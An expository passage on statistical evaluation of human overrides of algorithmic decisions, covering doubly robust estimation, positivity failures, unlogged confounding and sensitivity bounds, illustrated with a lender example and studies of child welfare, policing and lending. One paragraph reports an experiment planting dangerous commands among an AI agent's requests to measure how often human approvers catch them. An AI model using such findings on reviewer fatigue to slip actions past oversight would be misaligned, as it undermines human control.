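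Double robustness protects against errors in the fitted models, but not against a failure of either condition. In the usual description of double robustness, a "correct" model is one that correctly describes the relationship with the logged features. A perfect model of defaults among approved borrowers can still be wrong about the people officers refused.

Positivity here requires only that reviewers sometimes follow the recommendation in every kind of case. They need not sometimes override it, because the override value is zero wherever they always follow it. When reviewers almost always follow it, though, there are few overrides to learn from. To value a different rule, such as the algorithm with a stricter cutoff, the analyst replaces A with that rule's decision and needs the probability that reviewers made the same decision.

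Analysts can check the log for positivity failures. If the algorithm recommends approving some applicants with a recent bankruptcy but officers refuse them all, weighting cannot represent these applicants because the log contains no approvals for them. The self-normalized estimate can hide this gap because it averages only the other applicants. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes the related technical failure, in which the weights no longer average one and self-normalizing introduces a bias that more data does not remove.

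In *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023) suggest treating such unanimous decisions as a sign of expertise in some settings. This may be sensible when surgeons never operate on a certain kind of patient. But it relies on trust in the reviewers where evidence is missing, so an analyst cannot use it to find out whether they deserve that trust.

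### The objection from private information

The assumption of no unlogged confounding requires that reviewers' private information does not predict outcomes. But private information is the main reason for letting people override an algorithm. In the lender's middle band, the assumption means that the 300 refused applicants would have defaulted at 12%, like the 1,700 approved ones. Even if the officers had phoned employers and refused the people who were about to lose their jobs, the estimate would still be that they lost 84 units by turning away 300 average applicants.

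The assumption also implies that some rule based on the logged features can do at least as well as the reviewers. Under the assumption, the reviewers' average result in any group of cases with the same logged features is a weighted average of the mean result of approving everyone and the mean result of refusing everyone. A weighted average cannot exceed the larger of the two means, so a rule that makes the better decision for each group does at least as well as the reviewers. An analyst who makes this assumption will therefore conclude, given enough data, that such a rule can replace the reviewers without loss, even if their private information is excellent.

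If the assumption is wrong, the lender could lose money. The officers approved 600 of the 2,000 applicants whom the algorithm would have refused, and 10% of them defaulted. Under the assumption, the other 1,400 would also default at 10%, so approving them would earn another 560 units. But the officers may have had favorable information about the 600. If 30% of the other 1,400 would default, lending to them would lose 1,120 units. Jung, Feller and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, warn that the predicted and actual effects of an algorithmic policy can differ sharply for this reason.

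There is evidence that such information exists. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) tests whether human judgements still help to predict outcomes after accounting for the features available to an algorithm. In emergency rooms, physicians' decisions to admit or discharge patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding reflected useful information that a standard risk score did not capture. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers, who try to change students' outcomes as well as predict them. A link between an adviser's action and a student's later outcome is harder to interpret, because the action may have caused the outcome. Such a link is necessary, but not sufficient, for concluding that the advice was expertly targeted.

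Ben-Michael and colleagues rely on random or as-good-as-random variation in whether the judge sees a recommendation. They do not assume that human decisions are unconfounded, because such decisions often depend on things researchers cannot observe. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, accept that assumption for a child welfare hotline, arguing that their data contain most of the information that call screeners use. They describe it as untestable but possibly reasonable. The assumption is easier to defend for staff who decide remotely from a screen whose contents are logged than for a judge who meets the defendant.

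If reviewers have only the logged features, the estimate measures whether they use those features better than the algorithm does. They might, if the algorithm uses only a few of them or has a badly placed cutoff, but an organisation could then get the same gain by improving the algorithm. The method can give a harsh override a positive value only in a kind of case where approved applicants lose money on average. Both of the lender's recommended bands are profitable, so its harsh overrides were bound to get a negative value, which was −166 units.

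The +74 is the sum of those −166 units and the observed +240 from lenient overrides. Only the −166 depends on the assumption, so the lender should report the two numbers separately. If the officers refused worse risks than they approved within each band, d is above 39 and the +74 is too low. An analyst can relax the assumption by degrees with bounds and sensitivity analysis, as *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) does.

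### A system that records its own probabilities

Both conditions are much easier to satisfy when a computer makes the decisions partly at random and records the probability of each one. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes how part of the system that arranges Netflix's homepage does this. The researchers used self-normalized weighting to estimate how much viewers' engagement would fall if Netflix removed a particular row of titles and the system filled the space with something else.

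The team compared their estimates with 11 experiments in which Netflix removed rows. The estimates accounted for about 82% of the variation in the experimental results (R² = 0.82). They limited the recorded probabilities to between 0.0001 and 0.9999 and required at least 100 observations per row.

Eleven experiments is a small sample, and R² can be high even when every estimate is too large by the same factor. Still, override studies seldom check logged estimates directly against experiments, and this check supports the weighting method where the system chooses using only logged information and chance. But a loan officer does not record a probability before refusing someone, and an analyst who estimates that probability from past decisions cannot recover the effect of the phone call.

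### Risk models for a specified decision

Past decisions also affect the algorithm's predictions, because a tool trained on historical outcomes predicts what happens under the decisions people made at the time. Suppose a child welfare agency investigates the families that look most dangerous, and the investigations prevent harm. Those families will have good outcomes in the data, so an ordinary risk model may score similar families as low risk. A screener who overrides that score and opens an investigation may be correcting an error that came from the training data.

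Coston and colleagues propose counterfactual risk models, which predict the outcome under one specified decision. For a hotline call, the natural choice is to predict the risk if nobody investigates. The model is trained only on calls that the agency did not investigate, but under the two conditions its predictions also apply to calls that the agency investigated.

To evaluate such a model on all calls, the researchers give each call a doubly robust stand-in for the outcome it would have had without an investigation. They compute it with the same expression as in V_DR, replacing "followed" with "not investigated". A tool's precision, the share of flagged calls that would have gone badly, is the average of the stand-ins over the calls it flags as high risk. Its recall, the share of bad outcomes that it would have flagged, is the sum of the stand-ins over flagged calls divided by their sum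 over all calls.

They tried this on over 30,000 calls to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, with more than 1,000 features per call. The outcome was another referral within six months. Earlier work had predicted whether the agency would remove the child from home, but this can happen only after an investigation, so it can't be used to estimate the risk to children whose families aren't investigated.

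Which model looked better depended on the evaluation method. The ordinary model looked better when both were evaluated against the recorded outcomes, and the two looked about equal when evaluated only on calls that nobody investigated. The counterfactual model looked better under the doubly robust evaluation. In a simulation where the researchers knew the true outcomes, the doubly robust evaluation came closest to the truth, while evaluating against the recorded outcomes made the worse model look better.

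The real data allowed a partial check, because social workers later placed some of the investigated children outside their homes, which suggests serious risk. At an investigation rate of about half of calls, the ordinary model would have screened out nearly 50% of these cases, and the counterfactual model 27%. This check relies on the social workers' judgement but not on the doubly robust calculation. An organisation should therefore find out what its tool predicts before counting overrides as errors.

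### Learning a new rule from the log

Counterfactual risk minimization is a method for choosing a decision rule with low "risk", meaning the expected loss of the whole rule. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) introduced it in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* for applications such as search engines and ad placement. In a counterfactual risk model, "risk" instead means the chance that a particular case turns out badly.

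They start from the weighted estimate of each candidate rule's loss. Picking the rule with the best estimate is risky, because rules that differ greatly from past decisions have very noisy estimates, and some will look good by luck. Their method therefore caps the weights and adds a penalty for noise, choosing the rule that minimizes

estimated loss + λ × √(variance / n)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one plan for restricting the lender's overrides has an estimated gain of 90 units with a standard error of 60, and another has a gain of 80 with a standard error of 20. With λ = 1 the scores are 30 and 60, so the lender would choose the second plan.

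The penalty accounts for sampling noise but not for private information. The method also requires the log to contain the probability of each past decision. Swaminathan and Joachims point out that if past decisions were deterministic, then in some cases no amount of data leads to a good rule.

Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2021), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback*, apply this approach to logs of human decisions. They train a decision algorithm together with a router that sends each new case either to the algorithm or to a person, which lets the algorithm concentrate on cases that people handle badly. The logs don't record how likely people were to make each decision, so the researchers estimate these probabilities with a model of past decisions. In tests on classification datasets with both simulated and real human responses, the combined system did better than people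 or the algorithm alone.

The researchers assume no unlogged confounding, and they state that giving the experts side information would violate this assumption. Under it, people can add value only because the algorithm is too simple to make full use of the features. This fits the experiments, where a more powerful model tended to reduce the combined system's advantage over the algorithm alone. A router trained this way can find cases where people use the recorded information better than the algorithm does, but it has no sound basis for finding cases where they know something that wasn't recorded.

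### Outcomes written in case notes

In social services, the result of a decision may appear only in a caseworker's notes, so the log has no usable Y until someone reads them. Language models can read the notes cheaply but make mistakes, and experts can read only some of the notes.

Nwankwo, Goldkind and Zhou (2025, *Optimal Causal Annotations*) and Chae, Nwankwo and colleagues (2026, *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records*) studied this problem with a nonprofit that does street outreach to homeless people. Expert coding indicated that 4.6% of the nonprofit's 2019 notes recorded a milestone towards a housing application. The rate from an off-the-shelf language model was 3.6 percentage points lower, so the model missed most of the milestones. After training on expert labels, it matched the experts' overall rate.

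Their solution applies the doubly robust idea a second time. A model predicts the outcome from every note, and experts label a sample. The estimate then corrects the predictions by adding the model's errors on the labelled notes, weighted by the inverse of each note's chance of selection. The researchers set those chances themselves, so the selection of notes for labelling cannot depend on anything unlogged. To reduce noise, they give higher chances to cases with uncertain outcomes and to clients who received an unusual level of outreach for their features. Nwankwo and colleagues needed 43–91% fewer labels than random selection to reach the same precision, depending on the dataset and estimator.

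Chae and colleagues used the approach to evaluate a change in policy over time. They estimate that moving each client up one fifth of the distribution of outreach intensity would raise the share whose housing placement improved from 22.5% to 27.9% (95% interval 23.0% to 32.8%). They assume that outreach depended only on administrative records, such as past contacts and placements, and not on what caseworkers had learned in conversation. They defend this by noting that staff typically set visits by geography and caseload targets. The assumption would be harder to defend for overrides, because the same notes that record the outcome may also contain the reviewer's reason for departing from the recommendation. An analyst with access to the notes should code both the outcome and the reason.

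## When reviewers almost always follow the recommendation

In many organisations, reviewers override only a few percent of recommendations. Their logs show roughly what the algorithm would have done alone, so they are good evidence about that system but offer little evidence about what would happen if reviewers overrode more often.

Suppose that, some years later, the lender's officers override only 100 of 10,000 recommendations, or 1%. The algorithm still recommends approving 8,000 applicants and refusing 2,000. The officers make 48 harsh overrides and 52 lenient ones. A new rule bars them from lending to anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of income. The table covers the 2,000 applicants the algorithm recommends refusing.

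| Group | Applicants | Officers approve | Approval rate | Weight per loan | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the cutoff | 400 | 40 | 10% | 10 | 4 |
| Far below the cutoff | 1,200 | 12 | 1% | 100 | 2 |
| Over the debt limit | 400 | 0 | 0% | none | unknown |

### Forbidden overrides and rare ones

*Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (Susmann, McClean and Díaz, 2025) distinguishes structural from practical failures of positivity. In a structural failure, some kind of case has no chance of receiving one of the decisions, as with the applicants over the debt limit. A log of a million applications would include 40,000 of these applicants but no repayment records for them.

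In a practical failure, the chance of an override is above zero but very small, as it is for applicants far below the cutoff. Their repayment rate is identified if there is no unlogged confounding, but a million applications would contain only about 1,200 loans to these applicants, so more data improves the estimate slowly.

The log may not show which kind of failure it contains. If officers were free to approve applicants over the limit and did so once in 200 cases, about 13% of samples of 400 such applicants would still contain no approvals. The analyst has to read the lending rules to find out whether these approvals were banned. If the ban is recent, older records may include some of these loans. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) describes an approach that treats a series of changing decision rules as a single rule, which can restore positivity if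 earlier rules allowed decisions that later ones forbid.

*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) analyzes how structural failures affect weighted estimates. The basic weighting formula assigns a result of zero to every decision that never occurs in the log. In one of the paper's examples, results range from −1 to 0, so zero is the best possible score. A rule with a true average of −0.7 can then look as good as one with −0.1 if 60% of the worse rule's decisions never occur in the log. An analyst could pick the worse rule even with unlimited data.

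Recording more features of each case may strengthen control of confounding but make positivity less likely to hold (Koo, Stuart and colleagues, 2026, *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*). For example, if the lender starts logging employer calls, the officers' reasons become visible, but there may be no approved applicant whose call went as badly as the refused applicants' calls.

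### One log, two questions

The lender could value the algorithm alone if it also knew whether the 48 applicants refused through harsh overrides would have defaulted. The 52 lenient overrides earned 46 − 30 = 16 units. If d of the 48 refused applicants would have defaulted, the total override value is 6d − 32 units, which is between −32 and +256, or between −0.003 and +0.026 units per application. This range is 0.029 units wide and needs no assumption about why officers refused people. In the earlier log, with 400 harsh overrides, the range was 0.24 units wide.

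The average value per override is much less certain. Dividing by 100 overrides instead of 10,000 applications gives a range of −0.32 to +2.56 units. For harsh overrides alone, the average could be anything from −1 to +5, the same range the lender could have given without the log.

Suppose the lender considers approving all 1,600 applicants in the first two rows of the table. Each loan the officers made then has to represent all the similar applicants, most of whom the officers refused.

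| Question | Cases used | Largest weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would the algorithm alone earn? | 9,900 | 1.11 | about 9,900 |
| What would approving the 1,600 earn? | 52 | 100 | about 21 |

The second estimate is a gain of 160 units, with a standard error of about 780. It depends heavily on the 12 loans to people far below the cutoff, 2 of whom defaulted. With one fewer default the estimate would be +760, and with one more it would be −440. The lender would need a hundred times as many applications to cut the standard error to a tenth of its size.

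An estimate can be more accurate without such rare cases. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) derives a minimum probability above which taking a decision sometimes always gives a lower mean squared error than never taking it. Below that level, either could be better. If the lender ignored the 12 loans and counted the whole group as zero, its error would be the group's true value, which would be smaller than the typical sampling error if approving the group would gain or lose less than about 775 units. But the lender would then be assuming the result for three quarters of the applicants it asked about.

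### Limiting the weights

Trimming drops the kinds of case in which one of the decisions is too rare. If the lender drops the kinds of applicant approved less than 5% of the time, only the 400 applicants just below the cutoff remain. The estimate is again a gain of 160 units, and its standard error falls to about 114, but it no longer covers the other 1,200 applicants.

Clipping keeps all the cases but caps their weights. With a cap of 20, the 12 loans far below the cutoff represent 240 applicants instead of 1,200, and the formula counts the other 960 as earning nothing. If 30% of this group would default, approving them all would lose 960 units, but the clipped estimate of that loss would average only 192 units.

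Clipping does less damage in a doubly robust estimator, where the outcome model still makes a prediction for everyone. *How Much Weak Overlap Can Doubly Robust T-Statistics Handle?* (2025) studies this combination and also finds that when overlap is only moderately weak, trimming at a fixed threshold can be less precise than leaving the weights alone, because it excludes some people.

Overlap weights gradually increase as decisions become more evenly divided. If a fraction p of similar applicants get loans, each approved applicant has weight 1 − p and each refused applicant has weight p. A group then counts in proportion to its size times p(1 − p). The 400 applicants just below the cutoff make up a quarter of the 1,600, but about 75% of the weighted population. The estimated gain per loan rises from 0.10 to 0.30 units only because the estimate now describes different people. As a compromise,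 Yang and Ding (2017), in *Asymptotic causal inference with observational studies trimmed by the estimated propensity scores*, propose a smooth version of trimming that lets the analyst account for uncertainty about who falls outside the threshold.

The overlap population may suit an organisation that wants to know how its reviewers handle contested cases. But if an organisation suspects that its algorithm misses a whole class of good applicants, trimming and overlap weights remove those applicants from the analysis. *DOLCE* (2025) makes this objection for "hidden positives", cases whose value could not be observed because of past decisions.

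### Filling in the missing outcomes

The lender could instead rely on an outcome model. Sachdeva and colleagues combine the two methods, using weighting where the log has data and the model's predictions where it has none. The result is only as accurate as those predictions, which the lender cannot check. They also tried limiting the options to new rules that seldom make decisions absent from the log, and found this particularly effective for choosing a rule. With that limit, however, the lender can never discover that a large departure from current practice would be better.

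*Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) uses logs from other domains to evaluate decisions missing from the original log. For example, a branch without the debt limit could supply repayment records, but only if its borrowers behave like those at branches with the limit.

Susmann and colleagues estimate the effect where both decisions are common enough. For the other cases, they assume the best and worst possible outcomes instead of predicting. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the range is as wide as the share of cases that lack overlap, before allowing for sampling error. They applied this to 5,735 hospital patients, 2,184 of whom had a catheter placed in the right side of the heart. A doubly robust 95% interval for the effect on 30-day survival covered every possible value, because a few patients had enormous weights. The new method's interval ran from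 −10 to −3 percentage points. The method still assumes no unlogged confounding, and it works well only when few cases lack overlap. For the lender's proposal, the 1,200 applicants far below the cutoff would alone contribute a range from −6,000 to +1,200 units.

A smoothness assumption can narrow such ranges. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) assumes that the average outcome changes by at most L for each unit of distance between cases. Each well-covered case then limits the possible average outcome in a nearby uncovered one, and the analyst keeps the tightest limits.

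Suppose a larger log shows that borrowers right at the 40% debt limit default at a rate of 20%. If the default rate changes by at most 1 percentage point per point of debt ratio, applicants at 50% would default at between 10% and 30%, and a loan to one of them would earn between −0.8 and +0.4 units. To conclude that these loans would lose money, the lender must assume that the rate changes by less than a third of a point per point of debt ratio. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) recommends reporting this kind of threshold, which measures how irregular outcomes would have to be to overturn a finding.

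L is hard to choose. Khan and colleagues tested their method on a public classification dataset, using a logging rule that never took the less likely actions. The data ruled out L = 1 once the samples were large enough. With L = 3, the intervals came within 0.01 of covering the true value in 65% of samples of 1,000 cases and 97% of samples of 10,000. With L = 5, the outcome could change completely between two cases that differed by 0.2 on a single feature scaled from 0 to 1, so neither case's outcome limited the other's. Cases where both decisions occur can reveal that L is too small, but the data cannot confirm that L is large enough for cases where only one decision occurs.

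The limits also converge slowly. With eight features, halving the error can take about a thousand times as much data. Standard confidence intervals do not apply, but Koo and colleagues construct valid ones for a related problem with continuous decisions. Their method would suit loan amounts better than loan approvals. In their study of pesticide exposure and hypertension, this method and one that assumed positivity led to different conclusions about a change in exposure that the data covered poorly.

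### Asking experts about the decision not taken

In *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, Tang and Wiens (2023) propose asking experts what would have happened under the other decision. A clinician might estimate how a patient would have done on a different treatment. The lender could ask experienced underwriters how likely applicants over the debt limit were to repay.

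Adding these answers to the log as extra cases biases the estimate. Tang and Wiens give an example with two equally common kinds of case, one always worth 1 and the other always worth 0, so every policy is worth 0.5. If the log has one case of each kind and an expert correctly annotates the first, the log then has two entries of the first kind and one of the second, and the estimate becomes 2/3. They fix this by dividing each case's total weight of 1 between its real outcome and its annotations, so that annotated cases do not count twice.

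Experts' annotations can also be wrong, and *CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2024) shows that imperfect annotations can make an estimate worse than having none. The safest of its three designs uses annotations only to train the outcome model in a doubly robust estimator, where real outcomes can correct the experts' mistakes. The proof that this removes bias requires positivity and known decision probabilities. Over the debt limit there are no real outcomes, so an underwriter's mistakes would remain in the estimate.

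*APRIL* (2025) replaces clinicians with language models, which makes annotation cheaper, and reports more accurate estimates on hospital records. In override studies, annotation also risks being circular, because if the annotators share the reviewers' beliefs about who defaults, their answers will tend to make the reviewers look right.

### Follow rates in deployed systems

Spanish police use VioGén to assess the risk that a man who has assaulted his partner will do so again. Officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases, according to a 2014 study cited in AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. Eticas' external audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, gives the same figure, but it relied on limited data, according to The Markup's *police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022). Officials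 still put the rate at about 95% in *an algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (The Star, 2024), a New York Times report.

Even at this rate, there may be many overrides. VioGén had handled 600,000 cases by January 2020, and 5% of that is 30,000. But according to both the audit and AlgorithmWatch, officers can raise the score but not lower it. If they cannot lower it, we cannot learn from these cases what would happen if they did, however many cases there are.

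RisCanvi estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. The evidence on how often staff agree with it is an official's remark. Eleven years after the tool was introduced, AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quoted the head of a rehabilitation service as saying that the staff who validate its results agree with them "in 95% of cases, if not more".

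People who supervise AI agents approve at similar rates. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of the agent's requests to act. The same users reject 39% of the plans it presents, so they do not simply agree with everything.

A high follow rate can result from either excellent or very poor review. Suppose reviewers override 3% of recommendations and are right each time. If 3% of the recommendations were wrong, the reviewers caught every error. If 20% were wrong, they caught only 15% of the errors, and 17% of all decisions are uncorrected mistakes.

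An organisation can separate these possibilities by planting known errors. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more requests, which fits what the company calls "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Testers might have been more careful on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result in support of replacing manual approval with an automated check. Still, the experiment measures attention directly, which a 97% approval rate cannot do.

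Bad outcomes are harder to interpret in cases where reviewers followed the recommendation. The New York Times found that, in a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, the system had scored 55 of the victims as at negligible or low risk. To say whether officers should have raised more scores, an analyst would also need to know how many other women had the same scores and how much extra protection would have reduced the danger. The outcome with extra protection is missing for every woman whose low score the police left unchanged.

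## Bounds and sensitivity analysis for reasons the log does not record

The adjusted estimate of +74 units, from the lender's original log of 10,000 applications, assumes no unlogged confounding. Sensitivity analysis measures how wrong that assumption would have to be to change the conclusion.

### Worst-case bounds

The most cautious approach is to assume nothing about why officers refused people. The number of defaulters, d, among the 400 harsh overrides can then be anything from 0 to 400, so the override value, 6d − 160, lies between −160 and +2,240 units. Economists call these worst-case bounds, or Manski bounds, after Charles Manski, who developed them around 1990.

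The overrides are profitable if d is at least 27, which covers 93% of its possible values. The bounds do not show which values of d are more probable, so 93% is not the probability that the overrides are profitable. A d of 390 would mean that officers had spotted defaulters almost perfectly.

The width of the range depends on the share of cases with missing outcomes, not on the size of the log. In a simulation by Guerdan and colleagues, a subgroup with 8% of the cases had narrower bounds than the whole population, because the existing policy approved 65% of that subgroup but only 50% of the whole population. Angelova and colleagues report a worst-case range of this kind for the share of bail judges who do worse than the algorithm.

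### Limiting the influence of private information

To narrow the range, the analyst has to limit how much the officers' private information could matter. The marginal sensitivity model, which Tan proposed in 2006, limits its effect on the odds of approval. (Odds are the chance of an event divided by the chance that it does not happen.) For applicants with logged features X, the model requires

1/Λ ≤ (odds of approval given X and whether the applicant would default) / (odds of approval given X) ≤ Λ

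Λ is the sensitivity parameter. A value of 1 means no unlogged confounding, and larger values allow private information more influence.

Officers approve 85% of the middle band, or odds of 5.67. If Λ is 2, the odds for applicants who would default lie between 2.83 and 11.33, so officers approve between 74% and 92% of them. The weight on each approved defaulter, which is 1.18 in the adjusted estimate, can then be anywhere from 1.09 to 1.35. The 204 observed defaulters in this band therefore imply between 18 and 72 defaulters among the 300 people refused, compared with 36 in the adjusted estimate.

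By Bayes' rule, Λ = 2 means that refused applicants default at between half and twice the rate of approved applicants with the same logged features. The same limit applies to their repayment rates, but it makes no difference here.

Rosenbaum's model assumes that the odds of approval for two applicants with the same logged features differ by a factor of at most Γ, whatever their unlogged features. If officers always refuse an applicant after finding a forged payslip, this factor is infinite. An analyst can avoid the problem by comparing applicants who would default with applicants who would repay, regardless of what the officers knew about them. Γ then limits the ratio of the odds of default among refused applicants to the odds among approved ones.

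The same number sets a stricter limit in Rosenbaum's model than in the marginal model. The marginal model limits how far each applicant's odds can be from the average for applicants with the same features. One applicant's odds can be Λ times that average and another's 1/Λ times it, so the two can differ by a factor of Λ².

| Largest factor allowed | Override value, marginal model | Override value, Rosenbaum's model |
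|---|---|---|
| 1 | +74 | +74 |
| 1.2 | +35 to +121 | +39 to +115 |
| 1.5 | −4 to +191 | +2 to +172 |
| 2 | −43 to +308 | −36 to +261 |
| No limit | −160 to +2,240 | −160 to +2,240 |

*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, by Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, limits the outcomes directly. For each kind of applicant, define

δ(X) = default rate among those refused − default rate among those approved

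The analyst sets a lower and an upper limit on δ(X). Setting both to zero gives the adjusted estimate, and setting them as wide as possible gives the worst-case bounds. Intermediate limits can be multiples of the approved applicants' default rate. With yes-or-no outcomes, the marginal model and Rosenbaum's model both imply limits of this form.

Rambachan and colleagues prefer this version because it is hard to reason about how unlogged facts influenced past choices by judges, doctors or managers. A credit analyst may have little idea how a phone call changed the odds of approval but still have a view on whether rejected applicants would default twice as often as accepted ones. Lenders already make rough adjustments of this kind when they estimate default rates for people they turned away.

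The lender may also be able to set the limits using another record, such as whether refused applicants later defaulted on a credit card elsewhere. Suppose 25% of the 300 refused applicants in the middle band did so, and that card and loan outcomes match for 90% of approved applicants. If they would match equally often for refused applicants, between 15% and 35% of the 300 would have defaulted on the loan, and refusing them was worth between −30 and +330 units. The lender can't check the match rate for people who never had the loan, but it can measure the rate in other customers.

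Random assignment can also narrow the range, for instance when a rota determines which officer gets a case or a lottery determines whether the officer sees the recommendation.

### The value at which the sign changes

An analyst can calculate how large a departure from the assumption would reverse the conclusion, instead of choosing one limit. The override value is zero when d is about 26.7, and the adjusted estimate of d is 39. For d to fall to 26.7, refused applicants' odds of default would have to be about 0.66 times those of approved applicants in the same band, which corresponds to Γ = 1.52 in Rosenbaum's model. The ratio of default rates would be 0.68, which corresponds to Λ = 1.46 in the marginal model.

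The overrides lose money only if the officers refused safer applicants than they approved within each band. If their private information was useful at all, they probably did the opposite. An analyst who assumes that refused applicants were at least as risky as approved ones can set the lower limit on δ(X) to zero, and the override value is then at least +74 at every upper limit.

The adjusted estimate of the value of the harsh overrides alone was −166 units. By the same calculation, they would break even if refused applicants' odds of default were about 1.9 times those of similar approved applicants.

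These thresholds don't account for sampling error in the observed rates. Even with no unlogged confounding, the 95% interval around +74 ran from −21 to +169, so the lender could not be confident of a gain. The whole interval would be above zero only if refused applicants defaulted roughly a tenth more often than approved ones.

Rambachan and colleagues report such a threshold for credit scores at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. They had 372,346 applications for personal loans, about a third of which led to a loan. The mean squared error of their benchmark score was 24% higher for applicants below the median income than for those above it. They then assumed that people without loans would have defaulted at least as often as similar borrowers, up to a set multiple of the borrowers' rate. The gap between the income groups persisted unless that multiple was at least 1.69. The area under the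 ROC curve, another measure of accuracy, showed almost no gap to begin with.

The assumption also affected who would get credit. The researchers built a second score that allowed for the possibility that people without loans would default up to twice as often as similar borrowers. If the bank lent only to the safest third of applicants, switching to this score would change the decision on 10.1% of all applications.

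### Judging whether the value is plausible

One way to judge a factor of 0.66 is to hide a logged feature and see how much confounding its absence would create. Suppose the lender's log had not recorded the risk band. Among the 8,000 applicants recommended for approval, those approved defaulted at a rate of 5.0%. The adjusted estimate for the 400 refused is 39 defaults, or 9.75%. The refused applicants would therefore have about 2.05 times the odds of default of approved applicants who looked the same in the log.

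An unlogged fact as influential as the risk band could therefore shift the odds by a factor of two, which would be more than enough to turn the +74 negative if the fact worked in the opposite direction to the risk band. But officers refused more people in the riskier band. If their private information worked in the same direction and with the same strength, d would be about 71, the override value would be about +268, and even the harsh overrides alone would make a small profit.

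The lender should therefore look for reasons why officers might have refused the safer applicants. Officers may have turned away good customers from a group they distrusted, and the log may not record that group. The log may also count applicants as refused when they declined an offer themselves. Rambachan and colleagues note that applicants may do this because a competing lender has made them another offer, so the refused group may contain some of the safest applicants. Recording declined offers separately removes this problem.

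Benchmarks of this kind have two weaknesses. The 9.75% comes from the adjusted estimate, so it assumes no unlogged confounding within bands. Also, hiding one feature in a log with hundreds may change little because the others carry much the same information, whereas the log may contain no substitute for the information from a phone call. Hiding groups of related features gives a more demanding benchmark. Coding the case notes for a sample of applications is better still, because it measures some of the information the main log lacks.

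A more basic objection is that nobody can test the sensitivity parameter with the log. Every d from 0 to 400 fits the same records, so the data cannot reject Λ = 1 or Λ = 10. Guerdan and colleagues set the parameter at 1.4 in simulations where they knew its true value. The bounds held while the true value stayed within that limit and failed once it went outside. An analyst with real data would not see this failure.

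The objection is correct, but it is a stronger argument against reporting a single range than against reporting the threshold. The sign changes at 0.66 because of the observed rates and the payoffs, regardless of what anyone believes about the officers. Reporting the threshold lets people who disagree about the officers argue about one number, which they cannot do when the assumption is hidden inside the adjusted estimate. An analyst who reports a range should choose the parameter before seeing which values give the desired result.

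### Bounding the difference directly

Subtracting one system's range from the other's also widens the bounds on their difference, because it counts the uncertainty about joint refusals twice. Guerdan and colleagues instead find the smallest and largest difference that any single set of missing outcomes could produce.

Accuracy counts both approving someone who repays and refusing someone who would default as correct. If j of the 1,400 applicants whom both systems refuse would have defaulted, the officers make 7,759 + d + j correct decisions and the algorithm makes 7,679 − d + j. The difference is 80 + 2d, which does not depend on j.

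The table shows the officers' performance minus the algorithm's, in percentage points, with no assumption about private information.

| Measure | Subtracting separate ranges | Bounding the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −13.2 to +22.8 | +0.8 to +8.8 |
| Share of refused applicants who would have defaulted | −73 to +97 | −3 to +27 |
| Share of approved applicants who would repay | −0.6 to +4.4 | −0.6 to +4.4 |

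The first method leaves it open which system was more accurate. The second shows that the officers were, whatever the refused applicants would have done. (They could still have lost money, because accuracy counts a missed good customer as heavily as a default that costs five times as much.)

The second row is the negative predictive value. Joint refusals cancel only partly here, because the same 1,400 people are a larger share of the officers' 1,800 refusals than of the algorithm's 2,000. The third row is the positive predictive value, which depends only on approved applicants, so joint refusals don't affect it and its range is the same under both methods. The range for the lender's earnings, −160 to +2,240, is also the same under both methods, because each refusal counts as 0 whatever the applicant would have done.

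The officers approved 540 good customers whom the algorithm would have refused, and refused at most 400 good customers whom it would have approved. They therefore approved a larger share of good customers than the algorithm would have. The number of good customers among the applicants that both refused affects the size of this difference but not its sign.

The method works with any assumption that limits the outcomes of refused cases, including the marginal model, Rosenbaum's model and a proxy such as credit card defaults. It can also allow a conclusion to hold under weaker assumptions. In one simulation, a difference in the share of positive cases selected remained clear up to Λ = 2.3 with the direct method, but only up to 1.4 with separate ranges.

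### A healthcare enrolment comparison

Guerdan and colleagues applied the method to a programme that gives extra care to high-risk patients. They used about 48,000 records from a synthetic version of a hospital dataset, which protects patients' privacy but preserves the original's means and covariances. In the existing system, physicians saw an algorithm's risk score and decided whom to enrol. The alternative was to enrol everyone whose predicted cost exceeded a cutoff.

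The data contained no physician identifiers, so the researchers could not compare strict and lenient physicians. They used the marginal sensitivity model with Λ = 1.2, which allows the patients left out to have between 0.83 and 1.2 times the risk of similar patients who were enrolled.

Physicians had enrolled only about 1% of patients, too few for informative bounds without strong assumptions. The researchers therefore kept all 452 enrolled patients and drew 2,000 of the others at random, which raised the enrolment rate in the sample to 18%. They used 40% of these 2,452 records to build the cost model and the rest for the comparison.

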